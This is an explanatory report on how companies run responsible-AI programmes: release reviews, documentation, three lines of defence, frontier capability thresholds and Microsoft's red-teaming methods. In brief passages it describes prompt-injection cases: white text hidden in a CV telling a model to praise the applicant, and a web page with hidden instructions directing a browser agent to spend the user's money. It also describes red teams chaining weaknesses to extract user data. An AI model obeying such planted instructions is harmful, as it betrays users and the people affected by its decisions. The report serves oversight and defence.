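# Responsible-AI Programmes Inside Companies: Risk Review, Documentation and Red Teaming

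## What a company's responsible-AI programme does

A responsible-AI programme consists of the people, rules and procedures by which a company identifies and reduces harms from the AI it builds or uses. For example, a hiring tool may rank women below equally qualified men, a chatbot may give a teenager dangerous medical advice, and a very capable model may help someone plan a cyberattack. Companies rely mainly on three practices to reduce these harms. They review a product's risks before release, document what it does and where it fails, and deliberately attack it to find weaknesses.

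Responsible-AI programmes grew out of statements of principle. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica reported that software used in American criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones, and in 2018 newspapers revealed that the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. Technology companies responded to this and similar criticism by publishing lists of values such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, cites a count of 36 prominent documents of this sort, with two from 2014 and 16 from 2018, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also puts the peak for technology companies in 2018. But a principle like "AI systems should treat all people fairly" does not specify which error rates an engineer should compare or who may hold back a launch. Green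 also points out that the early ethics boards could not veto projects. So companies began to hire staff whom Metcalf, Moss and boyd, in *Owning Ethics*, call "ethics owners", because in corporate speech owning something means being responsible for it, often across several divisions. Companies then wrote standards that turned each principle into requirements (Microsoft's first version dates from 2019) and set up reviews to check that teams met them. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a survey of 161 studies, describe a similar shift from improvised work by individual advocates in the early studies to dedicated jobs and routines in those from 2023 onwards.

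### The practices and their order

Risk review means working out what harm a system could do and deciding whether, and on what conditions, the company may release it. Documentation, in the definition that Deng and colleagues use, means recording how a team designed, built, deployed and evaluated a system, where those details bear on the company's responsible-AI principles. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The three overlap in time, and we can see how they fit together by imagining a new feature in recruitment software that reads job applications and writes a short summary of each one for the hiring manager.

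The product team starts by registering the feature in a company inventory, with its purpose, the model (the trained program) it runs on and its planned launch date. This clerical step lets reviewers know the feature exists so they can examine it.

The next step is triage, which sorts submitted cases by risk so that the riskier ones get closer review. The team answers a few factual questions, such as whether the feature affects anyone's access to work, credit or health care, and whether it can take actions by itself. Factual questions work better than asking the team whether its product is dangerous, because the team may not know and has a reason to say no. A spelling corrector would probably go through on a standard checklist, whereas the recruitment feature, which affects people's livelihoods, would go to specialists. A mistake at this stage is serious, because a risky product sent through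 on the checklist may never reach a reviewer who could spot the problem.

When a case needs closer review, the team writes an impact assessment, a structured document that describes the system's purpose, the people it affects, its possible harms and the planned safeguards. For the recruitment feature, those people include the applicants, who did not choose the software and may not know it exists.

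Testing then takes two forms. In systematic measurement, testers run a fixed set of inputs and score the results. They might submit a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often one of the pair gets a less favourable summary. A later team can check the resulting rate by running the same inputs again. Red teamers work without a fixed set. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes red teaming as unstructured testing meant to find risks that standard evaluations might miss. For example, a red teamer might hide white text in a CV instructing the model to praise the candidate. Red teaming produces examples, which show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. If a red team finds nothing, the product may be sound, or the team may have lacked time or imagination.

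When tests turn up a problem, the team changes the feature and tests it again. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, describes the full loop. Developers identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, developers add safeguards and repeat the process.

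At sign-off, someone with authority accepts the remaining risk, attaches conditions or refuses the release. This is the release review itself, which a model, product or feature must pass before the company makes it available. After sign-off, the company may publish a model card, a short standard document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits, or a system card, which is longer and covers the product as released, including its safety tests and safeguards. Most of the paperwork stays inside the company, so outsiders who read the card see only part of it.

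Monitoring begins once people use the product. Staff review usage data, complaints and incident reports, and send the feature back to assessment if they find a serious enough problem. A big change to the product should also lead to a new assessment. For example, if a company replaces the model behind a recruitment feature with a newer one, the old test results may no longer hold.

### Who owns a risk and who checks

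The product team knows the system best and also has the most to gain from shipping it. Large companies in banking and other industries have long had the same problem, and they usually address it with the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the standard version.

The people who build and sell a product form the first line, and they own its risks no matter who else gets involved. The second line is a separate function, such as risk management or compliance, which supplies expertise and challenges the product team's judgement. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the first two do their jobs and answers to the board of directors instead of the executives. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies this model to AI providers, with the department that develops and operates the system as the first line, the risk-management department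 as the second and the auditors as the third.

Although the lines are numbered, all the roles operate at the same time, according to the IIA. The standard version also treats the challengers as part of management, and so never fully independent of it, even if their chief reports directly to the board. A responsible-AI office is often in this position. If it helps a team design safeguards and then approves the launch, its work may be valuable, but it cannot also give the board an independent opinion of that work. Internal auditors keep their independence by staying out of such decisions and by not vouching for anything they have recently run themselves.

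Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, found no sign in public documents that the big technology companies or the medium-sized AI laboratories had adopted the model. The big companies did have internal audit departments, though these often neglected risks to society. Members of ethics, safety and policy teams rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management, though their teams seem suited to the role of challenger. Schuett would generally rather leave the job with risk and legal departments than spread it further.

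In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) observe that developers hire outsiders to test particular model capabilities and certify their information security, but they see little evidence that anyone vouches for the company's controls as a whole. They separate three things an auditor could examine: the model, the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response) and the governance above both. An auditor examining governance would check, for instance, whether executives can override the release gate and whether they have. The European Commission's code now includes something close to the three lines of defence. Companies that sign it must assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance to named roles or bodies, and the executive who monitors the risks may not also run research or product development.

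Schuett looked for good studies of whether the three lines reduce risk, in AI or elsewhere, and found none. The nearest evidence covers only internal audit. In one survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, which is weak evidence that risk actually fell. Critics of the model say that several layers of checking can create a false sense of security, because the people in each layer assume that another will catch the problem. They also say that reviewers may see only what the product team chooses to show them. This last criticism seems especially serious for release review, where much of what a reviewer reads comes from the team under review.

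### Responsible AI, content safety and frontier safety

Companies also divide the work by type of harm. A responsible-AI team in the narrow sense usually covers the widest range of products, including prediction software that generates no text or images. It deals with unfair treatment, privacy, explainability and the effects on people who never use the product, and it tends to run the impact assessments.

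A content-safety team writes rules for what a system may produce on subjects such as child safety, sexual content and medical information. It also builds the filters that enforce these rules and watches for users who try to get around them. The work is similar to content moderation on a social network, except that the company's own product generates the content.

Frontier-safety teams work on the most severe risks from the most capable models: biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control. Their main document is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for severe risks, which usually includes capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model can give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, the company must tighten security and restrict access before going further.

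The narrow focus of existing frameworks leaves gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they put less emphasis on harms such as unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent. A company could therefore keep every promise in its framework and still release an image generator that undresses people in photographs. Preventing this is the content-safety team's job, and a company's frontier team will not necessarily make up for a weak content-safety team.

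In practice, the teams' work overlaps. A request for help in growing a pathogen breaks a content rule and also tests a frontier capability, so one filter may serve both teams. The frameworks also differ in scope. The chip maker Nvidia's lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and the AI developer Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation. All the teams may also need the same few red teamers and contribute to the same launch decision. Still, evidence about one kind of work does not carry over to another, so careful testing for biological risk does not show whether the recruitment feature is fair to applicants.

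### Four questions about the evidence

When a company says that its programme works, it could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. Four questions separate them:

1. Did the company do the activity at all?
2. Did it do the activity well?
3. Did the product change as a result?
4. Did the change reduce harm?

For the recruitment feature, a dated assessment with a reviewer's name would answer the first question. Answering the second would require knowing what the reviewer looked for and whether a competent person would have found more. One way to find out is to plant a known flaw and see whether the reviewer finds it.

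The third question calls for comparing the feature before and after review, but this comparison can overstate or understate the review's effect. The team might have fixed a flaw without the review. Or it might have fixed the flaw before submitting the feature because it knew a review was coming, an effect that won't appear in the review's records. A low rate of changes is therefore a reason to ask whether reviewers approve everything, but not proof that they do.

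The fourth question is the hardest, because it requires knowing what would have happened without the programme. Companies cannot easily count harms that did not occur, and they know little about people outside their user base. Staff who do this work ran into the problem early. According to the research institute Data & Society's (2020) summary of *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020), an interview and fieldwork study, the industry's usual metrics often could not capture the effects of their work. Evidence is still lacking on how much mitigations reduce risk in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Academic research has not filled the gap, partly because most of it consists of interviews.

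Companies mostly publish volume figures. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in a year, and Google reports more than 350 exercises by one of its red teams in 2025. These figures show that a programme is active, but not how thorough its work is or whether it changes products. Two companies could each report 1,000 reviews even if reviewers at one spent twenty minutes on each case and approved every product unchanged, while reviewers at the other spent weeks on each case, sent 200 products back for repairs and stopped ten.

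Growth in the number of reviews is also hard to interpret. The number may rise because the company reviews a larger share of its products, launches more of them, or has begun to count each feature separately. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know how many launches should have been reviewed and how many of those were not. A company could also hold many reviews only to look serious about ethics. Green cites an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley, which found that showing how seriously a company took ethics could matter more than making real changes to a product.

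## Company records: how releases are reviewed and who can stop them

Microsoft publishes enough for outsiders to follow a product through its release reviews, but it doesn't show how often a review stops a release. The rules come from the company's Responsible AI Standard, first written in 2019. Microsoft published a revised version in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in 2023. Over the next two years it issued separate guidance on newer features, such as assistants that remember past conversations. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rebuild the whole Standard in Microsoft's latest reporting year, which ended in June 2026.

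### Microsoft's Standard and the routes through it

The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including systems it tailors to a single customer. The Deployer Chapter, which has no predecessor, covers applications that other companies built and Microsoft gives to its staff or offers through its websites and products. A deployer usually knows less than the developer about how an application was made, so teams start from the developer's documentation and then assess the risks of their intended use.

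Developers' requirements depend on whether they are building a model, a platform on which customers build their own systems, or a finished application. Each has core requirements that always apply. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) or chatbots that hold long, personal conversations. A team building such a chatbot must meet the core requirements for applications and a new Sensitive Interactions Policy. The policy requires the team to keep the chatbot from behaving like a person and to set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Microsoft can add a scenario for a new kind of risk without rewriting the other requirements.

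At Microsoft, software assigns each product a risk level and a matching set of requirements based on its team's answers to a few factual questions. Microsoft changed the rules for this sorting during the year and added quality checks on the results. It does not report what those checks found, so outsiders cannot tell how often a risky product gets the lighter review.

The riskiest uses go to the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team in the company's Office of Responsible AI. Three triggers send a case there, and one is enough:

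- The system could have a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets health care first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might.
- It could restrict people's human rights, as cameras with image recognition might if they discouraged people from gathering in public.

The recruitment feature from the previous section would meet the first test. The triggers cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a team cannot avoid review just by citing a harmless purpose. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the reviewers include engineers, lawyers and social scientists, and they can call on a wider panel with expertise in areas such as human rights and privacy. The review ends with requirements that often go beyond those in the Standard.

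Reviewers set such requirements for Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. The main worry was that a draft might contain something the radiologist had not found. The product team therefore left the feature off by default and made it impossible to file a draft in a patient's record until a radiologist had checked and approved it. More than 100 radiologists then tried it on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Microsoft treats this as a good result, and it may be. But the acceptance rate could also be high because tired radiologists had begun to approve drafts without reading them closely, so we can't tell from it whether the human check works.

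Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary scheme of the G7 and the OECD, defines two further categories of use. Restricted uses are ones on which the Office of Responsible AI has placed specific limits. When the EU AI Act banned practices such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character), Microsoft added matching restrictions, surveyed its engineering teams for existing systems that might violate them, and kept the survey questions in its intake software. The new Deployer Chapter prohibits any deployment in a restricted category. Unsupported uses are foreseeable ones for which a team did not design or test the system, or which it advises customers to avoid. Classifying a use as unsupported warns customers but does not block the use.

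### Who decides at Microsoft

"Champions" in Microsoft's product groups help colleagues apply the Standard day to day. Above them, division leads run the process and report to corporate vice presidents, who answer for their own groups' compliance. These vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter and is led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The programme's leaders also report regularly to the board of directors through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

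A council that meets four times a year cannot decide dozens of cases a week, so most release decisions must happen at lower levels, though Microsoft is vague about where. In its account of Phi, a family of small language models, Microsoft says the model team worked closely with responsible-AI experts to determine when a model was safe enough to release. That sounds like a joint decision, but Microsoft does not explain who has the last word when the two groups disagree. The vice presidents would be natural arbiters, but some of them also run the groups that want to ship the product, which puts them in the first of the three lines of defence.

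### One product through review: MAI-Image

Microsoft's MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 models generate images from text. Microsoft released the first in autumn 2025 and the second in spring 2026. Its case study covers each stage from the initial list of risks to monitoring after launch.

The development teams first identified explicit violence, nudity and dangers to children as the main risks. This list matters because the later tests mostly follow it. It omits deceptive pictures of real people, even though Microsoft describes deepfakes elsewhere in the same document as a growing form of misuse. For MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose language model, the teams drew up a broader list that included cyberattacks and the risks of agents.

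Next, the teams filtered violent images and child sexual abuse material out of the training data, so that the models would be less able to reproduce them. They then evaluated MAI-Image-1 in five steps:

1. They tested the bare model with no filters. It produced some harmful pictures when testers gave it hostile prompts or tried to trick it.
2. They switched on filters that check both the user's request and the finished picture. The filters worked well overall but missed some borderline cases.
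3. They ran the filtered model on an internal collection of hostile prompts. A small share of the pictures needed a closer look, and the team added more detectors.
4. They repeated the test on a public benchmarking platform. The improved filters blocked more pictures, and the remaining cases were highly ambiguous.
5. They looked at child safety separately and found that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive, although it would now also block some harmless pictures.

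The fifth step records that the team accepted a worse product for some users to lower the risk to children. Company reports rarely include such trade-offs.

MAI-Image-2 inherited these filters. Staff also examined more than 2,000 of its pictures by hand and found very few that might be harmful, which they described as ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The company concluded that the risk was low. A sample of this size can reveal common failures but easily miss rare ones. If a model produced one seriously harmful picture in every 10,000, there would be about an 82% chance (0.9999 to the power of 2,000) that 2,000 random pictures would contain none. At the same rate, millions of pictures would include hundreds of harmful ones. Microsoft's prompts may have been harder than everyday ones, which would make the check stronger, but the company doesn't describe them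 in enough detail to tell.

Microsoft added further checks for each way it offered the model. Before customers could try MAI-Image-2 on Foundry, the company's platform for building AI systems, staff ran central evaluations and then tightened the filters for pictures of children. The team behind Bing Image Creator, a consumer product, added its own checks on requests, instructions to steer the model in doubtful cases and automated evaluation of the finished pictures. Assessment teams reviewed the results at every release checkpoint. After launch, staff monitor what the filters flag and adjust them.

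The case study is fairly good evidence that the product changed between the first test and the release. It is weaker evidence about the effect of review, because the model team seems to have made most of the changes after its own tests, and Microsoft does not separate those from changes that the assessment teams demanded. The case study also gives no failure rates for any of the five steps, but Microsoft does give figures for its Phi models. After several rounds of testing and repair, it measured an average 75% reduction in harmful content from the Phi-3 models. One Phi-4 model guessed sensitive facts about speakers from their voices, such as their country of origin, in 27% of test prompts, and an added safety instruction cut this to 0.4%. However, Microsoft released the model openly, so developers who download it can leave the instruction out.

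### What the caseload figures show

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative-AI cases (about 48 a week) and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases (about nine a week). Adding the two figures would probably count some cases twice, since generative AI made up 77% of Sensitive Uses consultations in 2024.

Both loads have grown quickly. The Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019. About 1,450 of them came in the six years or so before the latest year, at four to five a week, half the current rate. The generative-AI total was a little over 1,300 in 2024. Microsoft says part of that work came from teams that replaced the model inside an existing product or added a language, so a "case" need not be a new product. Nearly 30% of the latest Sensitive Uses cases were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in health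 care and life sciences. The reviewers therefore also examine deals that Microsoft's sales teams want to close, and the company may lose a contract if a review is delayed.

Reviewing 48 cases a week would occupy slightly more than one full-time reviewer at an hour per case, or about 19 at two working days per case. Microsoft gives neither the number of reviewers nor the time they spend, so either estimate fits the published figures.

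Microsoft also gives no count of cases that reviewers refused, sent back for changes or delayed. It describes the same figure of nearly 2,500 as cases submitted, reviews conducted and releases assessed, which makes the outcomes even harder to work out. If all three were exact, every case submitted in the year would have led to a release or been about to. The company is probably using the words loosely, but nobody outside can check. The case studies do not help, because companies choose which ones to publish. The release chapters of the 2025 and 2026 reports contain seven case studies in total, and in all seven the product reached users.

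Several different programmes could produce these records. Reviewers might refuse 50 products a year without disclosing it, to protect commercial secrets. Or they might refuse none, because teams drop bad ideas before review or because reviewers have no power to refuse. To tell these apart, we would need to know how many cases teams withdrew, how many passed only with conditions, how long reviews took, and how often an executive overruled a reviewer. Microsoft's software already tracks which teams have completed their requirements, so at least some of this should be easy to count.

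Incident records could also help check how well release reviews work. Microsoft reports that every AI incident in 2024 involved people deliberately misusing its products, and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. This may mean that the reviews catch ordinary failures well, or that such failures go unreported. A job applicant who receives an unfairly poor summary, for example, will probably never find out. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Matching those cases to earlier release reviews would show which problems the reviewers had seen, missed or accepted, but Microsoft has not published such a comparison.

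### Google's review forums

Google separates the review of models from the review of the products built on them. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through the company's general launch software, central reviews by risk experts and several forums for particular kinds of application. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks.) The council advises on long-term risks and opportunities but does not approve launches.

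The division makes sense because a model can be acceptable in one product and dangerous in another. Google tested its Gemini 3 model extensively before release, but letting Gemini act inside the Chrome browser created new problems. For instance, a web page could contain hidden instructions to spend the user's money. Google added a second model that can veto actions the user did not ask for, restricted which sites the agent may interact with, and required the user to confirm purchases. Reviewers looking only at the model could hardly have specified all these safeguards.

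With two levels of review, each may rely too heavily on the other. A product reviewer may assume that the model forum has dealt with a danger, while the forum expects the product team to add a filter. Google names its forums, which many companies don't do, but its descriptions of them omit their members and the number of launches they have turned down. Its public account therefore shows that a model needs the forum's approval, but not how hard it is to get.

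### Meta's automated review

Meta has gone furthest in replacing case-by-case review with software. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an investigation for the American broadcaster NPR, cites internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it reached billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

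Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it would audit the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. In the European Union, decisions would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

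Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later objected to NPR's account in an interview with the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, which summarised it in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, though he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision. He said that people write rules in advance, such as how quickly a product must delete certain data, that software applies them, and that anything the rules do not cover goes to a person.

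Both accounts describe software that applies prepared rules to most projects, and they differ mainly over whether to call the result an AI decision. Sherman's example is persuasive up to a point, because software will ask about data deletion every time and a busy reviewer may not. But a rule can only cover a danger that its author thought of. One employee close to the process told Allyn and Bond that the assessors' job was to provide "the human perspective of how things can go wrong", which is most useful for dangers nobody has written down. The system can pass such a case to a person only if it detects it from the team's own answers.

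By 2026 the new process was Meta's standard approach. Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. He writes that manual review should be "the fallback — not the default". AI fills in forms, looks up the legal requirements, scans proposals for problems and usually does the first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on difficult cases.

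If Meta did 20,000 reviews a year, automated 90% of them and made a serious mistake in 1% of the automated cases, about 180 flawed decisions would go through each year. Auditing a random 5% of the automated cases would find about nine of these on average. That would be enough to reveal a problem, but the other 171 products would already be in use. Automation would still be safer if human reviewers made serious mistakes in 2% of cases. Protti claims that the new system is faster and more accurate but gives no error rate for either method, and justifying the change would require comparing the two.

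Protti also argues that automation frees experts for harder work, but this depends on the company keeping the experts. Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Meta cut an unspecified number of jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025. Protti explained that technology could now handle routine processes. The cuts may have affected only people who did routine work, but a company that automates a task and also reduces its staff does not necessarily spend more time on difficult cases.

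### Release decisions based on capability

In the reviews described so far, reviewers mostly ask what a product is for and whom it could hurt. Developers of the most advanced models also ask what a model can do, whatever anyone plans to use it for. Under their frontier safety frameworks, the answer partly determines whether they may release it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. The company will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior employees called the Safety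 Advisory Group reads both, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a safety and security committee of the board oversees the decision.

So the advisory group cannot stop a release by itself. This arrangement is defensible because the leadership is answerable for the company's decisions and should not be able to blame a committee. But the people under the most commercial pressure to launch can overrule the safety advice. Much then depends on the board committee, especially on whether it steps in before a disputed launch or only hears about it afterwards.

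OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, the company's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this classification, which under the rules obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards.

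The example shows a strength of thresholds, since OpenAI had committed itself to a response before it had a model that needed one, and the classification took effect before release. It also shows a weakness, because the company bound by the rules can change them. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, while Astra was approaching the threshold, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* for the technology news site The Next Web. The breach was a security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rewrite after an incident may well make the rules stricter, but outsiders can judge that only by comparing the old and new texts, and by then the company may already have made the decision that mattered.

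There is also some doubt about who does the work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute matters because the advisory group relies on the reports it receives. If the specialists who write them lose time or independence, the decisions can get worse even if the formal decision rights don't change.

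OpenAI has begun to apply checks earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training run of an advanced model that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The company presents this as a goal and offers only initial guidelines. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, for use inside the company and for public release. The change reflects a general limit of release review, since a model that can break into computers may do damage during testing, before anyone has asked to launch it.

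In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shows how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The two documents can define catastrophic risk differently, and only the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on how much computing power went into a model, so readers need to know which one a company statement refers to.

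Microsoft and Google use thresholds alongside their other reviews. Microsoft tracks whether a model could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, or could do expert-level work by itself. It can release a low- or medium-risk model with suitable safeguards, but a high- or critical-risk model needs further review and protection first. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause both development and deployment. Google has "Critical Capability Levels", including a recent one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also published a report explaining why it considered Gemini 3 safe to release.

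All these rules rely on words such as "sufficiently" or "appropriate". A threshold sets when a company must do more, but people still have to judge how much is enough. They can therefore disagree as they do in other reviews, though a threshold makes it harder for the company to ignore the question.

Capability thresholds and reviews of individual uses catch different risks. A fairly weak model that ranks job applicants would never reach a threshold for cyberattacks, but it would trigger a Sensitive Uses review at Microsoft. Astra would have crossed OpenAI's threshold even if nobody had planned a product around it. Underestimating a model's capabilities affects every product that uses the model, while the damage from misjudging one use is usually limited to that product. But a company has to judge hundreds or thousands of uses correctly every year. A company that sells both advanced models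 and everyday applications seems to need both kinds of review.

### Central or local, fast or careful

Each of these companies divides review between a central office and its product teams. A central office can apply the same standard everywhere and see patterns that a single team would miss. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, for example, it opens cases for other services that use similar models. Its Sensitive Uses team has also used its cases to write guidance on audio systems, image editing and agents before the company had formal policies for them.

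Product teams can fix a problem while they are still writing the code, but they also want to launch, and Meta judges them on how quickly they do. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He added that self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Krieger left before Meta automated its reviews, so his comments are evidence about the incentives but not about how the new system performs.

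It is probably better to let teams do most of the assessment but not decide alone how risky their product is. Microsoft's routing questions and Meta's questionnaire both come close to this, although Meta's teams also confirm their own compliance at the end. With fairly little work, a central office could check a random sample of low-risk cases before launch and publish how often it disagreed with the teams.

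Speed is a harder problem, because slow reviews have drawbacks that their defenders tend to overlook. Teams that expect to wait weeks may describe their product in a way that avoids review, and delays hold back useful features, including safety features. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality will need to use more AI in its reviews, with human checks. After reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, similarly credited automation with helping it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. That may be true of tests that a computer can run and score, but the argument is less convincing for the time people need to think about the results and debate them.

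Some safeguards cost money instead of time. Constantin reported that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds a computing overhead of about 20%. This expense is stronger evidence of commitment than a count of reviews, because a company that cared only about appearances could find something cheaper.

Microsoft's usual compromise is to release in stages. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, qualified for a Sensitive Uses review, went to early users in March 2026 and became generally available in June. Staged release can reveal problems that reviewers did not foresee. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office software, passed privacy, security and responsible-AI reviews before each release, but Microsoft did not let customers' administrators turn off web search separately until November 2024, after customers had complained. However,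 the first users carry the risk, and they may not resemble later users. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions and can draw on a person's health records, opened in May 2026 to selected adults in the United States. Microsoft will learn little from their experience about how it would respond to a fifteen-year-old, or to a patient in a country with a different health system.

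## Company records: how red-team exercises are run and what they find

The people who approve a release rarely attack the product themselves, so they rely on test results. Red teams supply most of the evidence about failures that nobody listed in advance. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft does this work. Microsoft's AI Red Team, set up in 2018, carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. An operation is a planned attack on one or more products, which other companies call an exercise. The paper is stronger on method than on results because it describes only five cases, which its authors chose.

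### From scope to severity rating

The team first decides what to test. Any new product can fail in more ways than a team has time to test, so Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The team can narrow the list by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read encoded text will not follow instructions hidden in it, so there is no need to test for that. A model is also far riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. For the recruitment feature from the first section, the worst outcomes might be that a good applicant loses an interview or that one applicant's details reach a stranger. The team would then ask what would have to go wrong for either to happen.

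The team also decides whom to imitate. Microsoft's testers call this person the actor, who doesn't have to be hostile. In the recruitment example, the actor could be an applicant trying to cheat, an honest applicant with an unusual career, or a manager who uploads the wrong file. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user runs into it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it, but most safety research assumes an attacker. In several operations, Microsoft's testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would answer.

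The choice of testers depends on the scope and the actor. A security engineer can break into an application but may not know whether an answer about medicine is dangerous. Microsoft's team lets AI models make simple judgements, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, and brings in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where it finds AI scoring less reliable. Language also affects the choice. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later stage of training. The team does not assume that this holds for languages with less training data. People also have to judge whether a reply would upset someone, which can expose them to a lot of disturbing material.

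Testers then probe the system, using each response to decide what to try next. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. In one operation, testers found that a model's safeguards were much weaker for pictures than for typed text. In another, they combined several weaknesses in one application to extract private user data. Testing the model alone would probably have missed this, because the damage depended on what the application allowed the model to do.

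Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT helps with the volume of testing by generating variations of an attack, sending them and scoring the replies, while people choose the targets and judge the difficult cases. Repetition matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. To look for gender stereotypes in an image generator, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give the totals, but if 40 of the 50 pictures for a prompt showed a male boss, the estimated rate would be 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a strong stereotype but not a slight one.

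The testers record the system, the actor, the steps they took, the weakness and its impact, so that someone else can reproduce the failure. Someone then has to rate how serious it is. Microsoft publishes a severity scale for security flaws in AI systems, which its response centre uses to sort reports:

| Rating | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker can take another user's data, and the user does not have to do anything |
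| Important | An attacker can do the same, but only if the user clicks on something |
| Moderate | An attacker can work out whether a particular confidential record was in the training data |
| Low | An attacker can work out the same about a public record |

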